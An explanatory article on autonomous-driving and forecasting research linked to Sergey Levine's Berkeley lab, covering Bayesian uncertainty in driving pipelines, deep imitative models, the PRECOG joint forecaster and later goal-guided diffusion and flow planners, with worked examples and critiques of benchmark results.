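# Autonomous driving and forecasting research at Sergey Levine's RAIL

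## The researchers and the 2017 case for Bayesian deep learning in driving

Between about 2018 and 2022, researchers in and around Sergey Levine's Robotic AI and Learning Lab (RAIL) at the University of California, Berkeley, worked on cars that learn to drive from recordings of human drivers. Their models plan by estimating what an expert driver would do, forecast how nearby drivers will respond, and flag scenes unlike those in their training data. Levine's recurring coauthors on this work were Nicholas Rhinehart and Rowan McAllister.

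The ideas began a little earlier, in England, where McAllister, Gal and colleagues (2017) argued in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that a self-driving car's software should carry its uncertainty forward from the sensors to the driving decision. They proposed doing this with Bayesian deep learning, which combines neural networks with probability theory so that a network's output includes a measure of how far to trust it. All seven authors were in the Department of Engineering at the University of Cambridge, and Yarin Gal and Adrian Weller were also at the Alan Turing Institute in London. Levine was not an author, but McAllister worked with him as a postdoc after finishing his doctorate at Cambridge that year.

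Rhinehart was at Carnegie Mellon University when he wrote his early papers with McAllister and Levine, who were at Berkeley. These affiliations appear on the title pages of *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control* (2018), by Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine, and *PRECOG* (2019), by Rhinehart, McAllister and colleagues. Rhinehart later became a postdoc with Levine, and *Contingencies from Observations* (2021), by Rhinehart, He and colleagues, lists him at Berkeley.

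Rhinehart joined the University of Toronto from the ride-hailing company Waymo in 2024 and is now an assistant professor there, according to the university's profile, *Read widely, build things, break them and figure out why they broke*. McAllister is a senior manager in automated driving at Toyota Research Institute, according to the institute's page *Dr. Rowan McAllister*. Levine remains a professor at Berkeley and co-founded the robotics company Physical Intelligence, which MoveTheNeedle.news profiled in *Physical Intelligence* (2026).

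### How a driving system works

Self-driving car software is usually a pipeline of perception, prediction and decision stages. Perception uses data from cameras, radar and LIDAR (which measures distance with laser pulses) to label what is in the scene, estimate the scene's geometry and locate the car. Prediction uses that description to estimate where other vehicles and pedestrians will go. The decision stage chooses a route and a path, then converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. McAllister and colleagues say predictions are usually limited to about 3.3 seconds ahead, the time a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs to cover the 100-metre range of a typical LIDAR.

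Neural networks can perform any of these stages or replace all of them at once. One way to train such a network is imitation learning, in which it learns to reproduce expert demonstrations, for example by matching the steering angle a driver chose for each camera image.

A system that learns this way tends to drift because its training data cover the situations the expert got into, and experts rarely get into bad ones. A small steering error puts the car slightly off the demonstrated path, where there are fewer demonstrations to go on, so the next output is a little worse and the errors compound. If the network makes a mistake with small probability ε at each of T steps and never recovers from one, the expected number of steps off course is about εT²/2, so doubling the length of the drive roughly quadruples that number. Real systems do recover from some mistakes, and Rhinehart and colleagues,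 who acknowledge the drift problem, also note that imitation methods perform well in practice in CARLA, the open-source driving simulator used for most of the experiments in this line of research. The main source of real traffic data is nuScenes, a public dataset of urban driving from Boston and Singapore.

Drift is one case of distribution shift, a difference between the scenes in a system's training data and the scenes it encounters in use. Epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model is right, is useful for detecting such a shift because it is high in unfamiliar scenes. More training data reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the observations or events themselves, such as an over-exposed image, and remains however much training data there is.

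A single probability hides the difference. Suppose two equally good networks forecast whether an oncoming car will turn. If both give 50%, the average is 50% and the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one gives 0% and the other 100%, the average is again 50%, but now the networks disagree and the uncertainty is epistemic. The Bayesian method extends this from two networks to every possible setting *w* of one network's weights, and counts each in proportion to its probability given the training data *D*:

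$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Here *x* is the input and *y* the output. The integral is far too large to compute for a real network, so practical results depend on how it is approximated. The split between the two uncertainties is a modelling convention, as Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, and the same variation can count as either kind depending on the model and its inputs. For example, a driver's intention to turn is mostly noise to a network that receives no information about indicator lights, but it becomes partly predictable if the network receives that information.

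### The argument of the 2017 paper

*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* opens with the first fatal crash of an assisted-driving system, in which a Tesla's perception software classified the white side of a trailer as bright sky. The error passed to motion planning, and the driver died. McAllister and colleagues conclude that making each component more accurate is necessary but not enough, because components that are each within tolerance can still combine to cause a disaster. They argue that every component should also output probabilities and accept the previous component's probabilities as input. Roboticists had long built components that output probabilities, but components that accepted them as input were rare, and McAllister and colleagues knew of no work on traffic prediction that took uncertain perception as its input. They sketch one way to do this, which is to build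 a map of the probability that each patch of road is occupied, weighting every tracked object by the probability that it exists and spreading it out according to the uncertainty in its location.

Their main illustration is a hypothetical self-driving car approaching an intersection while an oncoming car prepares to turn across its path. The perception stage detects the oncoming car but misses that it is in the turning lane with its indicator flashing. If perception passes on only its best guess, the prediction stage has no basis for predicting a turn, and the two cars collide. A Bayesian system may make the same wrong guess, but it also passes on the probabilities that the other car exists, that it is in the turning lane and that its indicator is on. The prediction stage can use these to compute the chance that the car will block the way. The decision stage then responds to the whole range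 of possible movements and avoids the crash.

As a made-up example, suppose perception assigns a 30% probability to a flashing indicator, and cars turn 90% of the time when the indicator is flashing and 5% of the time when it isn't. If the system rounds the 30% down to "no indicator", it predicts a 5% chance of a turn. If it carries the 30% forward, it predicts 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05, or just over 30%, which is reason enough to slow down. Passing probabilities along helps only as far as the first probabilities are accurate. If perception had assigned the indicator 1% instead of 30%, the predicted chance of a turn would be about 6%, almost the same as with rounding.

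To get those probabilities out of a neural network, the paper suggests dropout as a pragmatic option. Dropout began as a training technique: at each training step the software switches off a random selection of the network's units, which discourages the network from fitting its data too closely. Gal had shown in earlier work that leaving dropout on after training gives an approximation to the Bayesian average. The software runs the same image through the network *K* times, each time with a different random selection switched off. Each selection amounts to a draw *w*ₖ from a simple on-or-off (Bernoulli) distribution over the weights, which stands in for the intractable *p*(*w* | *D*):

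$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(y \mid x, w_k)$$

The prediction is the average of the runs, and the variation between them measures epistemic uncertainty. The method is attractive because a network that already uses dropout needs almost no modification.

Safety in this sense is one of the paper's three themes. The second is interpretability, meaning that the car can explain what it observes and why it acts. If a passenger asks why the car suddenly moved left, it should be able to answer, for example, that it was giving a cyclist more room. The authors suggest maps of which parts of an image most affect a decision, and readable intermediate outputs such as depth and object labels, even where engineers train the whole pipeline as one. The third theme, compliance, means obeying the law and passengers' reasonable wishes, such as a request to slow down. The authors include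 interpretability and compliance because passengers have to feel safe as well as be safe. The Berkeley papers addressed safety far more than these two themes.

*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* is part proposal and part survey. It reports no driving experiments, on the road or in simulation. Its only images of working software are uncertainty maps from prototypes that label street scenes and estimate depth.

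### Four claims to hold later work against

McAllister and colleagues are doubtful about ensembles, in which engineers train several models separately on the same task and use their disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty. They warn that ensemble uncertainties may be the wrong kind for safety, and that there may be no meaningful way to combine them across a pipeline. They offer little argument for this, and the field has mostly come to favor ensembles. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the gold standard for the quality of uncertainty estimates, and McAllister and Gal themselves later used ensembles for planning. This doesn't quite refute the warning, since a good estimate from one component may still combine badly with the next component's.

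The researchers' second claim is that their own pipeline has a weakness. Predicting first and deciding afterwards assumes that the rest of the world moves independently of the car, but other drivers react to it, which matters a great deal at a merge or a four-way stop. The assumption also makes the forecasts useless at longer range. Three to ten seconds ahead, the possible positions of the other vehicles can cover the entire road, leaving a cautious planner with no safe path. The researchers propose predicting the surroundings and the car's own decisions jointly, which PRECOG set out to do two years later.

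They also want engineers to judge each component by its effect on the driving. Training a perception network in isolation may put as much emphasis on the outlines of clouds as on the vehicle directly ahead. Pixel-by-pixel accuracy rewards this, even though missed objects matter more. They would make journey-level measures such as crashes, comfort and efficiency the final test, although they admit that dividing the credit among components is hard in a large system. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) applies the same idea, weighting perception uncertainty by how much resolving it would lower the cost of the driving plan.

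Finally, the paper argues against judging autonomous cars by how closely they match human drivers, because the aim is to drive much more safely than people do. The average error in steering angle, a common measure at the time, also makes little sense unless one knows where the human driver was heading. It suggests measuring the probability of a collision or the expected number of road users hit, together with comfort and progress towards the destination, because a car that minimised collisions alone would never move. This is in some tension with the imitative models that McAllister went on to build, which score a trajectory (a sequence of future positions) by how likely an expert would be to follow it. The two are compatible if imitation guides the training and a different measure is used for evaluation.

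### Whether the uncertainty is accurate and fast enough

The proposal needs probabilities that are accurate and quick to compute, and the main objection is that approximate Bayesian methods fall short on both. McAllister and colleagues concede much of this. They write that existing approximations can underestimate the variance because they assume too much independence, and that passing uncertainty forward as a set of samples is of limited use in real time. They leave finding an efficient representation as an open problem.

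An early driving test came from Oxford, with Gal as a co-author. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) trained networks to steer from a single camera in CARLA and compared three approximations: dropout, variational inference (which fits a simple distribution to the weights) and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (a slower sampling method that assumes less). In one test, with an obstacle 40 metres ahead, a rule slowed or stopped the car when uncertainty crossed preset thresholds. In unfamiliar conditions, the rule raised the variational network's estimated probability of staying safe from 0.00 to 0.90. In familiar conditions, the car never stopped needlessly. These results support the 2017 position, but they come from one simple scenario in which braking was always the right answer.

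Dropout did worse on a roundabout, where the networks drove in weather absent from their training data. Its safety estimate was 0.87 before the rainy runs were included and 0.58 after, compared with 0.91 for variational inference across all weathers. The dropout network drove badly in rain, but these figures measure only driving, so they don't show whether its uncertainty rose as it should have.

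Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) tested this more directly in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*. They fitted small networks to points from a known curve, leaving a gap in the middle of the data. Two standard Bayesian methods gave wider error bands in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, as they should. With dropout, the band stayed about the same width everywhere. Combining dropout networks from different random starting points made the band widen where it should, but this requires training an ensemble. These are toy problems, and the researchers want more experiments before anyone rejects dropout outright, but a measure that stays flat where data are missing fails at the task the 2017 paper proposed it for. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) also finds that dropout often understates epistemic uncertainty.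 In driving, *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) used uncertainty to weight errors on recorded data, and the resulting metric's correlation with actual driving scores rose from 0.69 to 0.80 when an ensemble replaced dropout.

The other half of the objection is speed. Under the statistical bound that Michelmore and colleagues use, it takes 738 samples to be 95% sure that an estimated probability is within 0.05 of the true value, and each sample requires another pass through at least part of the network. Engineers use far fewer samples or do the extra computation at another stage. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) uses five dropout passes, only during training, to decide which situations the system should practise. This adds no computation during driving, but the car then lacks the uncertainty estimate on the road that McAllister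 and colleagues wanted. Gillis and Trappenberg point to a more promising option, networks that measure in a single pass how far an input lies from the training data. Some of these networks detect unfamiliar inputs about as well as the best methods.

Passing uncertainty between components also remains an open problem. *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026) states that existing systems still lack a principled, real-time way to do this from perception through to planning, and proposes a pipeline to fill the gap. McAllister has returned to the problem as a co-author of *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026), by Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, which states that most autonomous vehicles operate without capturing the uncertainty in what they perceive.

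Shah and colleagues gave the same planner forecasts from two nearly identical models and let it drive in simulated traffic that reacted to it. One model, HAICU, takes in the perception system's probabilities for what each object is, which the other, Trajectron++, does not use. With eight-second forecasts, the planner scored 0.79 out of 1 with HAICU and 0.55 with Trajectron++, even though HAICU's predicted positions were less accurate, off by 5.7 metres on average against 4.7. A crude forecast in which every vehicle holds its current velocity scored 0.72. The comparison is good evidence for judging a component by the driving it produces, but weaker evidence for passing uncertainty along, because the simulator supplied no class probabilities and HAICU had to run without them.

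## Deep imitative models: planning with a learned model of expert driving

Plain imitation learning gives a passenger no way to choose a destination. If the recorded drivers sometimes turned left at a junction and sometimes right, a network that copies them will make one turn or the other regardless of where the passenger wants to go. Engineers can add commands such as "turn left" to the training data, but the car then handles only the commands it was trained on.

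By contrast, a planner with a reward function can head for any destination, because it searches through the movements the car could make and picks the one with the highest reward. But its model of the car covers every physically possible movement, including mounting the kerb and driving into oncoming traffic. Engineers have to write a reward that rules out the bad ones, which is slow work because the planner may take any bad route they forgot to penalise.

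Rhinehart and colleagues combined the two approaches in *Deep Imitative Models*. They trained an imitative model, a probability density *q* that scores how likely an expert driver would be to follow a given trajectory in a given scene. The goal comes in only when the car is driving. The planner then chooses the trajectory

$$s^* = \arg\max_s \; \big[ \log q(s \mid \phi) + \log p(G \mid s, \phi) \big]$$

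Here *s* is the trajectory, *G* is the goal, and *φ* is the scene: a LIDAR map, the car's recent positions and the state of the traffic light. The first term is high for trajectories that resemble the expert's driving and very low for one that crosses a pavement. The second term, the goal likelihood, scores how well a trajectory reaches the goal, using a function that engineers write by hand. The sum follows from Bayes' rule, under which the probability of a trajectory given the goal is proportional to the product of the two corresponding probabilities. The remaining factor, *p*(*G* | *φ*), is omitted because it is the same for every trajectory. Engineers can change the goal without retraining the model because the goal appears only in the second term.

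### The density model

The first term requires a model that can compute an exact density for any trajectory, which many forecasting models can't do. Rhinehart already had one, which Rhinehart, Kitani and Vernaza introduced in *R2P2* (2018) to forecast where a car would go, without planning or controlling anything. R2P2 is a normalizing flow, an invertible function that turns simple random noise into complex outputs and allows an exact calculation of their density. It builds a trajectory one position at a time:

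$$S_t = \underbrace{2S_{t-1} - S_{t-2}}_{\text{constant velocity}} + \underbrace{m_\theta(S_{1:t-1}, \phi)}_{\text{learned correction}} + \underbrace{\sigma_\theta(S_{1:t-1}, \phi)\, Z_t}_{\text{scaled noise}}$$

Suppose a car on a straight road was at 9 metres and then, a tenth of a second later, at 10. At constant velocity it would reach 11 metres next. Because there is a queue ahead, the network outputs a correction of −0.03 metres, which amounts to gentle braking, and a noise scale of 0.02. If the random draw *Z* is 1, the next position is 11 − 0.03 + 0.02 = 10.99 metres. The driving model repeats this step 40 times to produce a four-second trajectory. Each correction depends on all the earlier positions, so a small difference in the early noise can grow into a left turn or a right turn, even though each step is drawn from an ordinary bell curve. The noise values are latent variables,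 which represent unobserved choices, such as which way the driver means to go.

Running the calculation backwards gives the density. For a car observed at 10.99 metres, the noise must have been (10.99 − 10.97) / 0.02 = 1, and the density of a standard normal draw of 1 is known. Writing *μ*ₜ for the constant-velocity guess plus the correction, the whole trajectory has

$$\log q(s \mid \phi) = \sum_t \Big[ \log \mathcal{N}(z_t; 0, I) - \log |\det \sigma_t| \Big], \qquad z_t = \sigma_t^{-1}(s_t - \mu_t)$$

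The second term in the sum accounts for how much the model stretches the noise, because spreading the same probability over more road lowers the probability density at each point.

The original R2P2 was trained both to give high density to the paths that drivers took and to avoid generating bad paths, such as ones through obstacles, which the first aim alone penalises too weakly. For the driving model, Rhinehart and colleagues describe only the first aim. That may be a weakness, since a planner searches for high scores and will find a bad path that scores too well. The researchers also added the traffic light to the model's inputs. Without it, the model couldn't react to lights, and after the car had stopped, it sometimes didn't score moving off again above staying still.

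### From waypoints to steering

A route planner, like the one in a satellite navigation system, first supplies waypoints along the road that roughly mark where the car could go, without accounting for other vehicles or timing. The software turns these waypoints into a goal likelihood, then plans by gradient ascent on the latent noise. It starts with random noise values, converts them into a trajectory, and scores the trajectory with the two-term sum. It then calculates how a small change to each noise value would alter the score, shifts the values in the direction that raises it, and repeats until the score stops improving. Rhinehart and colleagues expected this to be numerically easier than adjusting the trajectory's positions directly, but they didn't formally compare the two.

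Once the plan is finished, a simple feedback controller compares the car's speed and heading with those the plan requires, and sets the throttle, brake and steering in proportion to the error. After a fixed number of control steps, the software observes the scene again and makes a new plan.

### Stating a goal

The strictest goals are sets of permitted end points. The likelihood is 1 if the trajectory ends in the set and 0 if it doesn't, so there is nothing to tune. The set can be a few points, a line along the route, or a region such as a stretch of lane. If the set is a region, the planner can calculate the best end point directly. The plan ends at the model's predicted final position if that lies inside the region, and on the region's edge otherwise.

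Softer goals use a Gaussian, so that the score falls gradually with distance from the waypoint. A Gaussian mixture does this for *K* waypoints at once:

$$p(G \mid s, \phi) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathcal{N}(g_k; s_T, \epsilon I)$$

A plan only has to end near one of the waypoints *g*ₖ, which helps when some are out of reach. The parameter *ε* sets how heavily the planner penalizes ending far from every waypoint. Engineers can also add costs, for instance from a map of potholes. For each position, the planner multiplies the likelihood by *e*⁻ᶜ, where *c* is the cost there, which subtracts the total cost from the log score.

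A made-up example shows the effect of *ε*. The route planner has put a waypoint in the wrong lane. Plan A stays in its lane and ends 3 metres from the waypoint, with log *q* = −2. Plan B changes lanes and reaches the waypoint, with log *q* = −9. Each plan's score is log *q* plus a goal term, which is −*d*²/(2*ε*) for a plan that ends at distance *d* from the waypoint, leaving out a constant that is the same for both plans. At *ε* = 0.5, plan A scores −2 − 9 = −11 and plan B scores −9, so the car changes into the wrong lane. At *ε* = 4, plan A scores about −3.1 and plan B still scores −9, so the car stays in its lane. The two plans score equally at an *ε* of about 0.64.

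The method still requires some hand-tuning. A large *ε* protects the car from bad waypoints, but it also weakens the influence of good waypoints that call for an unusual manoeuvre. This tuning is much less work than writing a full reward function, because the engineers set the strength of one preference and the learned density covers the rest of driving.

### The CARLA tests

The training data were 25 hours of driving in Town01, one of CARLA's maps, with 100 other vehicles on the roads. The "expert" was CARLA's own autopilot, not a person. Rhinehart and colleagues then tested the planner in Town01 and in Town02, which was absent from the training data. An episode counted as a success if the car reached its destination without a collision. The results for Town02 with traffic were:

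| Method | Success | Red lights run | Time in wrong lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitative model, Gaussian mixture | 100% | 12% | 0.11% |
| Same, with waypoints adjusted to the traffic light | 92% | 0% | 0.05% |
| Imitative model, exact end points | 84% | 35% | 0.13% |
| Imitative model, regions | 88% | 54% | 0.13% |
| Imitation baseline with the same inputs | 36% | 0% | 1.11% |
| Reward-based planner with the same inputs | 48% | 54% | 20.6% |
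| Best earlier method, using a camera | 66% | 64% (from tests without traffic) | not reported |

The methods' success rates differed mostly in traffic. On empty roads in Town02, the best earlier method succeeded in 90% of episodes and the reward-based planner in 96%, about as often as the imitative model. The reward-based planner assumed that other cars would keep a constant speed and couldn't detect lanes in the LIDAR data, so it drifted into oncoming traffic.

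The comparison with earlier methods is weaker than 100% against 66% suggests. Those methods worked from camera images, while the imitative model had LIDAR, and the simulator also supplied its true position and the state of the traffic light. Two baselines with the same inputs did even worse than the camera methods, which suggests that the inputs don't explain the whole gap. But Rhinehart and colleagues built both baselines themselves, and the imitation one succeeded in only 17% of episodes in its own training town, where published camera methods managed 81% to 92%, so it's a poor guide to how a well-tuned competitor would do. They did set their own methods a harder task, a drive to the furthest point on the map, when earlier tests often used shorter routes.

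There were also few episodes. The imitative model's success rates are all multiples of 4%, which is consistent with 25 drives per setting. If so, 92% and 100% differ by two drives.

The tests with bad waypoints and potholes used ten episodes in each town. One test put every waypoint on the wrong side of the road and raised *ε* so that the density could outweigh the waypoints. The car succeeded in all ten episodes in Town01 and seven in Town02, and spent 0.34% of its time in the wrong lane in Town01 and 3.16% in Town02. In another test, half of the waypoints were decoys, displaced at random with a standard deviation of 8 metres. Success fell to 70% in Town01 and 50% in Town02, partly because a decoy near a junction can land on another drivable road. The density doesn't rule out such a decoy, since an expert might well have taken that road.

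For the pothole test, Rhinehart and colleagues placed simulated potholes in a cost map that the planner received only while driving. The training data contained no pothole avoidance. In Town01, the car hit 177 of 230 potholes without the cost map and 10 of 230 with it, while success fell from 100% to 90%. In Town02, hits fell from 82 to 35 of 154, and success fell from 100% to 70%. The car avoided potholes by driving closer to the centre line and sometimes crossing it. This is good evidence that a planner can follow a new objective without retraining. It also shows that an objective that pulls the car away from the expert's usual path can make driving less safe.

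### What the density leaves out

The density *q* represents variety in expert behaviour, which is aleatoric uncertainty. At a junction where experts go both ways, it has two peaks, and both are correct. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, similarly describes R2P2's latent variable as a way to capture variability in future trajectories. Because the density comes from one network with one set of weights, it contains no measure of epistemic uncertainty, which cars should have according to the 2017 paper. In a strange scene, the network still outputs a correction and a noise scale at every step, and its density still adds up to 1 over all trajectories. Some trajectory will always score best, and its score may be high even if a second network trained on the same data would rank it last.

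Rhinehart and colleagues tested whether the planning score could flag bad plans. They set a threshold one standard deviation below the mean score for plans to places where the expert went. In 1,650 new scenes, the threshold flagged 97.5% of plans to waypoints 2.5 metres off the road, and 90.2% of the plans it flagged were bad, in a calculation where half of all plans were bad. It also flagged about 11% of plans to the expert's own destinations, so if only one plan in a hundred were bad, fewer than one in ten flagged plans would be bad. The test varied the goal more than the scene, so it shows that the score can flag a bad destination on a familiar kind of road, but not that it can flag an unfamiliar road. Later tests found serious failures on unfamiliar roads.

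### Goal-guided planners in 2025 and 2026

The 2018 scores are now only of historical interest. Bench2Drive, a current benchmark that also runs in CARLA, has 220 routes and is far harder. *GuideFlow* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports a 51% success rate on it, slightly ahead of the 50% for the system it builds on. UniAD, a well-known earlier system, scored 16%.

The split between a learned prior and a goal added at driving time has lasted better than the scores. Many recent planners use diffusion models. Engineers add noise to recorded trajectories and train a network to remove it, and the car then produces a plan by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up in steps. Levine co-wrote an early paper on planning this way, *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (2022). For driving, Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving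 with Flexible Guidance*, define the target behaviour as

$$p(s) \propto q(s)\, e^{-E(s)}$$

where *q* is the learned distribution of driving and *E* is a cost chosen at driving time. Taking logarithms gives log *q* − *E*, which is the imitative model's formula with a cost as the goal. The procedure differs, since a diffusion planner draws a sample from the reshaped distribution instead of climbing to its highest point. It also needs only the direction in which log *q* increases, which makes it easier to use very expressive networks. The exact density that R2P2 provides, and with it the simple check on bad plans, no longer comes for free.

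Zheng and colleagues wrote penalties for departing from a target speed, discomfort, collisions and leaving the road. In one example, with only the collision penalty, the car left the road to avoid a vehicle approaching from behind. Adding the off-road penalty kept it on the road. They tested the planner on nuPlan, a benchmark of recorded traffic scenes with scores from 0 to 100. On the standard Val14 set, it scored 89.87 when other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and 82.80 when they reacted to the car. But these scores measure the planner as a whole, and the evidence for the added penalties is a handful of examples.

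Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the costs directly in *G2DP*, whose method is the closest to the pothole map. A second network predicts which patches of road other vehicles will occupy at each moment, and the planner combines this with a map of progress along the route. A number *λ* sets the strength of the cost, much as 1/*ε* does for a waypoint. On nuPlan's hard scenes, with traffic that doesn't react, the cost map raised the score from 76.70 to 80.05. Costs based on distances to individual vehicles lowered it to 74.74 because the car swerved late and abruptly, even though the planner had those vehicles' true future positions. Setting *λ* to 0.8 or more also tended to lower the score. A badly designed cost can therefore make driving worse even when the prior is good, which is consistent with the lost episodes in the pothole test.

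Later work has applied the idea to diffusion models and to testing planners. *FeaXDrive* (2026) applies a cost for leaving the drivable area while a diffusion planner generates its plan. In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026), the same trained model either plans for the self-driving car or, with different guidance, makes other vehicles cut in or brake sharply to test a planner.

Planners that use flow matching, which learns a direct route from noise to trajectory and needs fewer steps, often include goals in training. *GoalFlow* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) chooses a goal point from thousands of candidates and feeds it to a network that was trained with goal points. This makes it less able than the imitative model to accept new kinds of goal. The main score on the NAVSIM benchmark multiplies collision and road-keeping scores by a weighted mix of safety margin, comfort and progress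 (*FeasibleFlow*, 2026). GoalFlow scored 90.3 out of 100, compared with 85.6 for a basic version without goals, and 92.1 when given the true end point. Human driving scored 94.8.

Xing and colleagues also address misplaced waypoints. Their planner generates a second trajectory with the goal hidden, and if the two trajectories differ greatly, it discards the goal and follows the second one. An imitative model instead makes a gradual trade-off, which *ε* controls.

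*ExecDiffuser* (Pei, Liang and colleagues, October 2026) reported an average of 85.62 across six nuPlan settings and a score of 92.6 on NAVSIM. Zheng and colleagues' planner averaged 81.60 under the same nuPlan protocol. PDM-Closed, which uses hand-written rules, has a reported average of 84.49, so ExecDiffuser's lead over it is smaller. ExecDiffuser is far ahead of PDM-Closed on hard scenes with non-reactive traffic, at 79.13 against 65.08, but slightly behind when the traffic reacts.

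Pei and colleagues argue that generating better plans doesn't guarantee better driving, because the car may pick one of the weaker plans. When they improved the generator but kept a selection rule based on imitation, the best available plan's score rose from 90.33 to 91.36, while the score of the plan the car followed fell from 89.82 to 89.64. They replaced the rule with a network that also uses predicted collisions, progress and the previous plan. An imitative model is vulnerable to the same problem because it uses a single score both to shape its plans and to choose between them.

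## Forecasting how other drivers respond: PRECOG and contingency planning

The planner in *Deep Imitative Models* forecasts only its own car's motion. Other vehicles appear as points in its LIDAR map, so it can't predict what they will do if the car pulls out. The 2017 paper had called for joint forecasts of the car and its surroundings, because drivers react to one another. In *PRECOG*, Rhinehart and colleagues built a model that makes joint forecasts, ESP (Estimating Social-forecast Probability), by extending R2P2 from one car to several.

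### Forecasting the cars together

ESP builds all the trajectories one step at a time. The position of car *a* at step *t* is

$$S_t^a = 2S_{t-1}^a - S_{t-2}^a + m_\theta^a(S_{1:t-1}, \phi) + \sigma_\theta^a(S_{1:t-1}, \phi)\, Z_t^a$$

This is R2P2's formula, except that *S*₁:ₜ₋₁ now contains the past positions of every car. If the car ahead brakes at one step, the correction for the car behind can respond at the next, 0.1 seconds later in the CARLA data and 0.2 seconds later in nuScenes. Each car also has its own latent variable at each step, independent of all the others, which represents the driver's decisions that past positions don't determine. The density of a joint future can still be computed exactly, as the product of the one-step densities over all cars and steps.

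Rhinehart and colleagues used a toy intersection to show the problem with forecasting each car separately. A human-driven car goes straight for four steps, then either turns left across the robot car's path or continues straight, with equal probability. The robot car drives straight unless the other car turns in front of it, in which case it turns too. The data contain only these two pairs of movements. A model that forecasts the cars separately can correctly predict that each turns half the time, but it pairs the forecasts at random. Half the pairs are then mismatched, such as a human-driven car turning left and a robot car driving straight into it. 50% of the samples from R2P2-MA, which forecasts this way, ended in a crash. ESP avoided this because its forecast of the robot car's later steps depends on which way the other car has gone. Both models closely matched the data in likelihood,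 so likelihood alone would not have revealed the problem.

### Fixing the robot car's choices

Conditional forecasting means predicting what all vehicles will do given that one of them pursues a stated goal. PRECOG (prediction conditioned on goals) does this by treating the robot car's latent variables *z*ʳ as decisions and leaving the other drivers' latent variables *Z*ʰ random. It looks for the *z*ʳ that maximises

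$$\mathcal{L}(z^r) = \mathbb{E}_{Z^h \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)} \big[ \log q(S \mid \phi) + \log p(G \mid S, \phi) \big]$$

where *S* is the joint future that *z*ʳ and *Z*ʰ produce together. The software draws 12 sets of latent values for the other drivers, averages the score over them, adjusts *z*ʳ to raise the average, and draws a new 12. It stops when ten adjustments in a row bring no improvement. With *z*ʳ fixed, it then draws the other drivers' values afresh to produce the forecast.

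The first term is now the density of everyone's movements, and the second is the goal likelihood from the single-car planner. Rhinehart and colleagues chose this density over that of the robot car's trajectory alone because it gives a low score to plans that reach the goal by forcing another driver into an unusual manoeuvre.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main error measure takes 12 joint samples from the model and keeps only the one closest to what happened:

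$$\hat{m} = \mathbb{E}\left[ \min_{k \le 12} \frac{1}{TA} \left\| S^* - S^{(k)} \right\|^2 \right]$$

Here *S** is the recorded future, *T* the number of steps and *A* the number of cars, so the result is a mean squared distance in square metres. The minimum is there so that a model isn't penalised for forecasting a right turn that the driver could have made but didn't. But it also makes the measure lenient, because the other 11 samples can be crashes without affecting the score, and a model that gives the true future a one-in-five chance scores almost as well as one that gives it nine in ten. The measure is still strict in requiring a single sample to be right about all the cars at once.

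On CARLA with two cars, in the town not used for training, ESP scored 0.39 and SocialGAN, an earlier forecaster, scored 0.90 (lower is better). SocialGAN uses only past positions, and ESP scored 0.63 without LIDAR, so nearly half of the gap came from the extra input. R2P2-MA had the same inputs as ESP, which makes it a better comparison for testing joint forecasting, and it scored 0.45. On nuScenes, which contains real traffic, the two were almost level for two cars, with ESP at 1.33 and R2P2-MA at 1.34. ESP's lead was clearly larger than the standard errors only with three cars, where it scored 1.71 and R2P2-MA scored 2.06.

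Rhinehart and colleagues write that their model has the best scores on both error and likelihood in every setting. For likelihood on nuScenes, this is true only if the best version of ESP is chosen separately for each number of cars. That means the version without LIDAR for two and three cars, the one with a road map for four, and the one that handles a varying number of cars for five. The standard ESP did worse than R2P2-MA with three, four and five cars (1.02 against 0.99, 1.05 against 1.02, and 1.08 against 1.05, where lower is better). Joint forecasting helped consistently in simulation, but the evidence from real traffic is mixed.

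Adding the robot car's goal improved the forecasts further. With two cars on nuScenes, the joint error fell from 1.09 to 0.51. Most of the drop came from the robot car's own error, which fell from 0.96 to 0.16, but the other car's error also fell, from 1.23 to 0.87. With five cars, the errors for the other four fell by 0.04 to 0.16, less than the standard errors in every case.

Part of the two-car gain would appear even if the cars ignored each other. Without a goal, the best of the 12 samples is a compromise between matching one car and matching the other. When the robot car's goal is given, all 12 samples match that car about equally well, so which one is best depends almost entirely on the other car. This is also consistent with the small gains for five cars, where a goal for one car still leaves four to match.

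The goal in these tests was the position that the robot car actually reached at the end of the recording, which a planner on the road would not know in advance. The researchers say that carrying out the plans was outside the scope of the paper, and no car drove any of them.

### Conditioning and intervening

*Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) raises a deeper objection to all models that condition on a recorded future. A planner needs to predict what other drivers will do if it makes the car pull out, but recordings show what they did when a driver chose to pull out, and drivers mostly do that when someone is already letting them in.

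Suppose oncoming drivers give way 30% of the time, and waiting drivers pull out 90% of the time when the oncoming driver gives way but only 1% of the time otherwise. In about 97% of the recordings where a car pulled out, the oncoming driver had given way. A planner that treats this figure as the effect of pulling out will predict that it will be let in almost every time. If it pulls out regardless of what the oncoming driver is doing, and this doesn't affect whether that driver gives way, it will be let in 30% of the time.

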